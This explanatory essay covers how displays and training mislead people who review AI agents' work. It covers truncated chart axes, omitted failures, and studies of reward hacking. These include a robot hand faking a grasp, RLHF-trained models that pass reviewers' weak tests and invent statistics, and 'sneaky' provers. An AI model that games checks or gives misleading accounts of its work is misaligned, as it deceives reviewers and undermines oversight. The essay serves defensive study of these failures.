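When experts re-examine approved work and find faults, the team still has to work out why its reviewers missed them. Sometimes a clear display contributed. It may have distorted true data, as a chart does when it makes a small improvement look large. It may have left out something the reviewer needed, such as a failed test. Or it may have come from a system trained to win people's approval, which can teach a system to make wrong work look right. These causes can combine, but they need different remedies, since redrawing a chart won't reveal a test that the agent never mentioned.

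### Bars that exaggerate a difference

Suppose the team asks an agent to make the to-do list load faster. The average loading time falls from 820 to 780 milliseconds, and the agent reports this in a bar chart. Here is the chart with an axis that starts at zero, and again with one that starts at 760:

```
Axis from 0
Before  █████████████████████  820 ms
After   ████████████████████   780 ms

Axis from 760
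Before  █████████████████████  820 ms
After   ███████                780 ms
```

Every number is correct in both charts. With the full axis, the second bar is 5% shorter than the first, which matches the data. With the truncated axis, the second bar is shorter by

(820 − 780) / (820 − 760) = 67%

Edward Tufte, who writes about statistical graphics, defined the "lie factor" as the change a chart shows divided by the change in the data. For this chart, it is about 14. A reviewer who relies on the bars might accept 300 lines of complicated new code for a gain that no user will notice.

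Pandey and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, ran an early experiment on deceptive charts with people recruited online. A class commentary, CMS.633's *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualization Comments*, says they tested four distortions and that all four led to major misreadings. A truncated axis, a stretched or squashed chart, and areas representing amounts can all make a difference look larger or smaller than it is. An upside-down axis makes the difference appear reversed.

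Researchers have since studied truncated bars the most. In *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) ran five studies and found that people saw differences as larger when the axis was truncated. The effect appeared in 83.5% of participants. If that figure counts everyone whose ratings were even slightly higher for truncated graphs, about half would have qualified by chance, which is still far fewer than 83.5%. Skill at reading graphs didn't predict how strongly truncation affected someone. PhD students in quantitative fields were also susceptible, though slightly less than those in the humanities when neither group had been warned.

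Warnings and accurate text don't solve the problem. The effect persisted after Yang and colleagues taught people about it. In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri found that people still exaggerated the difference when the chart explicitly marked where the axis was cut. In *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations*, O'Brien (2017) gave 256 people charts with an accurate explanatory paragraph, and those who saw distorted charts still misinterpreted the information. An agent's accurate written summary may therefore not correct a misleading impression from its chart.

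### Reading values and judging importance

Truncation does much less harm when people have to read off a number. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, found that it didn't impair estimates of the difference between two bars. Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*, compared 14 kinds of misleading graph and found truncated bars among the least harmful. They analysed answers from 68 students, who each saw 112 graphs, half of them distorted, and answered a question about the data in each.

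The results are odds ratios. The last column below shows what each one means for a reader who would answer correctly 80% of the time with the undistorted graph.

| Distortion | Odds ratio | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph with uneven time intervals | 15.4 | 21% |
| Line graph with an upside-down axis | 7.1 | 36% |
| Line graph with two vertical axes | 6.3 | 39% |
| Pie chart with a 3D effect | 4.2 | 49% |
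| Bar graph with a truncated axis | 1.4 | 74% |

The ranking is only approximate because the question formats differed. For the three line graphs in the table, students chose from a list that included the answer the distortion suggested. For the truncated bars, they typed in a number, and a range of numbers counted as correct. The instructions told everyone to extract the information quickly, as people do on social media, so a careful reviewer might do better, though a tired one probably wouldn't.

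Displays of agents' work could easily include measurements taken at uneven intervals. If an agent measures errors on days 1, 2, 3 and 30 and draws the four points at equal distances, a slow decline over four weeks looks like a steep one over four days.

The results for truncated bars conflict less than they appear to. People can read the labels and calculate that 820 minus 780 is 40, yet still have the impression that the improvement was big. Reviewers need to both calculate the difference and judge its size, and their decision to accept a change often depends on that impression. A team could ask reviewers to write down the difference in milliseconds before deciding whether it matters. This takes a few seconds, but none of these experiments tested it.

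Starting every axis at zero can hide important changes, and Correll and colleagues give examples in which truncating the axis helps the reader. Suppose a service's availability falls from 99.9% to 99.0%. On a full axis, the two bars look nearly identical, but the service is down ten times as long. It is better to chart the downtime in this case, because that axis can start at zero and still show the change.

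These experiments show that people misread distorted charts, but not how often agents draw them. None of the experiments asked people to accept or reject an agent's work based on a chart the agent had drawn.

### The claim that any chart persuades

A broader worry is that charts persuade people even when they are accurate and add nothing. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that a trivial graph made people more likely to believe a drug was effective. According to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*, 67% of participants believed a written claim about the drug's effectiveness, and 97% believed it when a simple graph repeated the claim. If that were generally true, an agent could win approval for bad work by adding any chart.

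*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) reports four experiments, with 623 people in total, that tried to reproduce the result. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and was sometimes less persuasive. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, but probably only very slightly.

A gap of 30 percentage points would have been hard to miss with that many people, so the original figure is probably far too high. The replication atlas in FORRT's *Blinded with science* lists no other replication attempt. Another reason for doubt is that Wansink's other research later came under scrutiny, as Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* recounts. A team therefore has no good reason to avoid accurate charts for fear that they are too persuasive.

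### Accurate displays that leave something out

A chart can have a proper axis and correct numbers and still mislead through what it omits. Suppose the agent's change has no effect on loading time, so that in any comparison the new version is equally likely to come out faster or slower. If the agent makes five comparisons and charts only the best one, the chance that it has an improvement to show is

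1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The reviewer can't discover this by studying the chart. A label that says "best of 5" would reveal it.

Written reports can also mislead reviewers by leaving out a problem. Suppose an agent can't find a file it needs, completes the rest of the task and never mentions the file. Its report reads like one from an agent that found and used the file. The failed attempt to open the file should still be in the log, where ordinary software could find it and show it to the reviewer.

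### The robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

Distortion and omission can result from training as well as from accidents of design. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found this in 2017 while teaching simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip looked better. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robots practised whatever behaviour it predicted people would prefer.

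OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People couldn't tell the difference from that angle, so they rewarded it as a success. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The training rewarded whatever looked right in the video, and hovering in front of the ball looked right, so the hand could learn to do this without any intention to deceive. The repair was simple because somebody had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. Someone with only the same camera view would have found it much harder.

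### Language models trained on approval

Developers now train language models with a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to read the argument, consult the text and decide which answer was right. In the second, another small model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. The participants did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

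Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
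| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. For programs, the reviewers' hit rate fell from about 70% to 52%.

Part of this could be that reviewers became more willing to accept everything. But that can't explain the 58.5% in the first row, because the model was right about half the time, and someone who accepted every answer would be wrong in only about 50% of cases. The arguments must have led people towards wrong answers or away from right ones.

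Lack of effort doesn't explain the results either. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the wrong outputs got past people

The programming task shows the mechanism most clearly. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore used the two simplest tests in an existing set as a stand-in for human approval, and rewarded the model for passing them. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

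In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which were the kind of check the model had learned to pass in training.

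When answering questions, the trained model made up evidence that people found convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the person judging it wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also picked out real fragments of the text that seemed to support its answer, which could mislead even someone who looked them up. People accepted more of the wrong answers with complete confidence, much as users of some trace displays felt surer about work whose errors they had missed.

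### A challenge to the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and finds serious problems with the question-answering task. The training program cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward model, which scored the arguments, received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on whether they sounded good.

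Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it didn't. The original result may therefore depend on details of the model or method as well as on the missing text.

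They found milder problems in the programming task. The training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't retrain that model, repeat the question-answering task with the other reward, or run a new study with people.

Despite this criticism, the experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to get past human checks when its training rewards appearance and gives it little opportunity to be right. Participants accepted more wrong outputs after the model's training, even though they had the text or could run the program. But the criticism makes the experiment poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk plausible but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

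The experiment is still relevant to software teams because a missing file or an unclear specification may make an agent's task impossible to complete. If training rewards the agent for getting its report approved, an honest account of the obstacle could earn less reward than a convincing account of success.

### Training for solutions that people can check

One alternative is to reward correct results instead of approval. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained this way misled people far less often when it was wrong. But correct results can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution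 became slower and less accurate as training went on.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for legibility, meaning that people can check a solution easily. Their method used a large model called the prover and a much smaller one called the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct from examples of right and wrong ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. In either role, a solution that is less convincing than average gets a fixed penalty.
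3. A new verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the process repeats.

The ideal outcome, which real models only approximate, is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover always produces a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. In reviewer terms, the verifier would have no false alarms on the helpful prover's work and a hit rate of 100% against the sneaky prover.

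After several rounds, the helpful prover's solutions were correct more often than the original model's, and people could judge them about as well. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and suggest that a model might avoid it by working out the answer first and then writing a separate proof for people to check.

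The training also made the model better at deceiving people. Sneaky solutions from early rounds contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single error, such as translating a phrase into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of the later ones, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. A clear, well-organised solution is therefore not a sign that the solution is right, unless the system that wrote it was rewarded for being both clear and correct.

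The method also needs training problems with known answers, which have been easier to supply for school maths than for most software projects. Checking a short calculation for forty-five seconds is also very different from reviewing a pull request for an hour.

### Keeping the agent from drawing its own report

A faithful rendering of the source record doesn't hide or invent anything that matters to the decision. The most direct way to get one is to have ordinary software generate it from the record by fixed rules. The software could copy "39 passed, 1 skipped" from the test output, list every command that failed, and show how many comparisons the agent ran. The agent then cannot leave out the missing file or choose a chart axis that makes its results look better.

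Fixed rules can still mislead reviewers if they are badly chosen. For example, software that starts every axis just below the smallest value will always exaggerate differences. The record can also be wrong, as in the pizza order whose log listed three items when the cart contained two. An agent that can edit the tests can change what the record contains without touching the report. These limits are reasons to choose the rules carefully and protect the record, but they don't make an agent's own summary any safer.

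A second AI system could write the report or check it when fixed rules aren't enough, for example to explain what a change is for. It shouldn't closely resemble the agent. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, verifiers of the same size as the prover didn't become harder to fool over successive rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself, although poorly chosen settings could also explain the result.

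A method that catches deliberate deception may not catch misleading work in general. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for signs of falsehood in a model's internal activity. It separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

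### AI checkers and images

AI checkers are particularly weak with images, which matters for screenshots, recordings and charts. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models on 2,876 short questions about images, with tasks ranging from reading text to visual tracking. People find the questions easy, but the models showed consistent weaknesses. A good score on other image tests is only limited reassurance, because a model can partly work out some of the answers from the wording of the question.

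A team can often avoid the problem by giving the checker the data behind the picture. A program can use the chart's settings to detect a truncated axis, and the web page's structure to detect a missing button. The reviewer can then look at the picture for faults the data doesn't describe, such as a button that is present but hidden behind a banner.

### Links, gaps and second views

Linking each claim to the raw material is a good way to catch fabrication. If the system in Wen and colleagues' experiment had had to link its quotations to the text, software could have searched for the exact words and rejected the fabricated quotations, though not the real fragments that the model had chosen selectively. In the experiment by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, links made checking faster but didn't help people find more errors, so a team shouldn't expect links alone to make reviewers more accurate.

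Omissions call for a display of what nobody checked. For the to-do application, the report might read:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Existing tests | 39 passed, 1 skipped by the agent |
| Delete button with one user | Worked |
| Delete button with two users | Not tested |

Software can produce the first row from the log. The last row would expose the fault, but it appears only if somebody has put "two users" on the list of things to check. A team could build that list from past failures. Rows marked "not tested" should also be at least as prominent as the successes, because green ticks seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers. No experiment described here has measured whether such a list helps people catch omissions.

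A second view can reveal what the first one hides, as the depth lines did for the robot hand. For the delete button, it could be a recording from another user's account showing that user's finished tasks disappear, and for a chart, it could be the same data on a full axis. In *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019) tested a version of this idea by letting people switch briefly between a standard bar chart and a truncated one. Switching reduced the exaggeration under some conditions, but people needed guidance to avoid confusion, and the order of the views seemed to affect how much they trusted the chart.

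A second view works best if training hasn't rewarded the agent for looking good in that view too. If developers train the agent on approvals from reviewers who see both recordings, it can learn to look right in both, just as the robot hand learned to look right from one camera. A team can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training and varying them, so that the agent can pass only by doing the work correctly.
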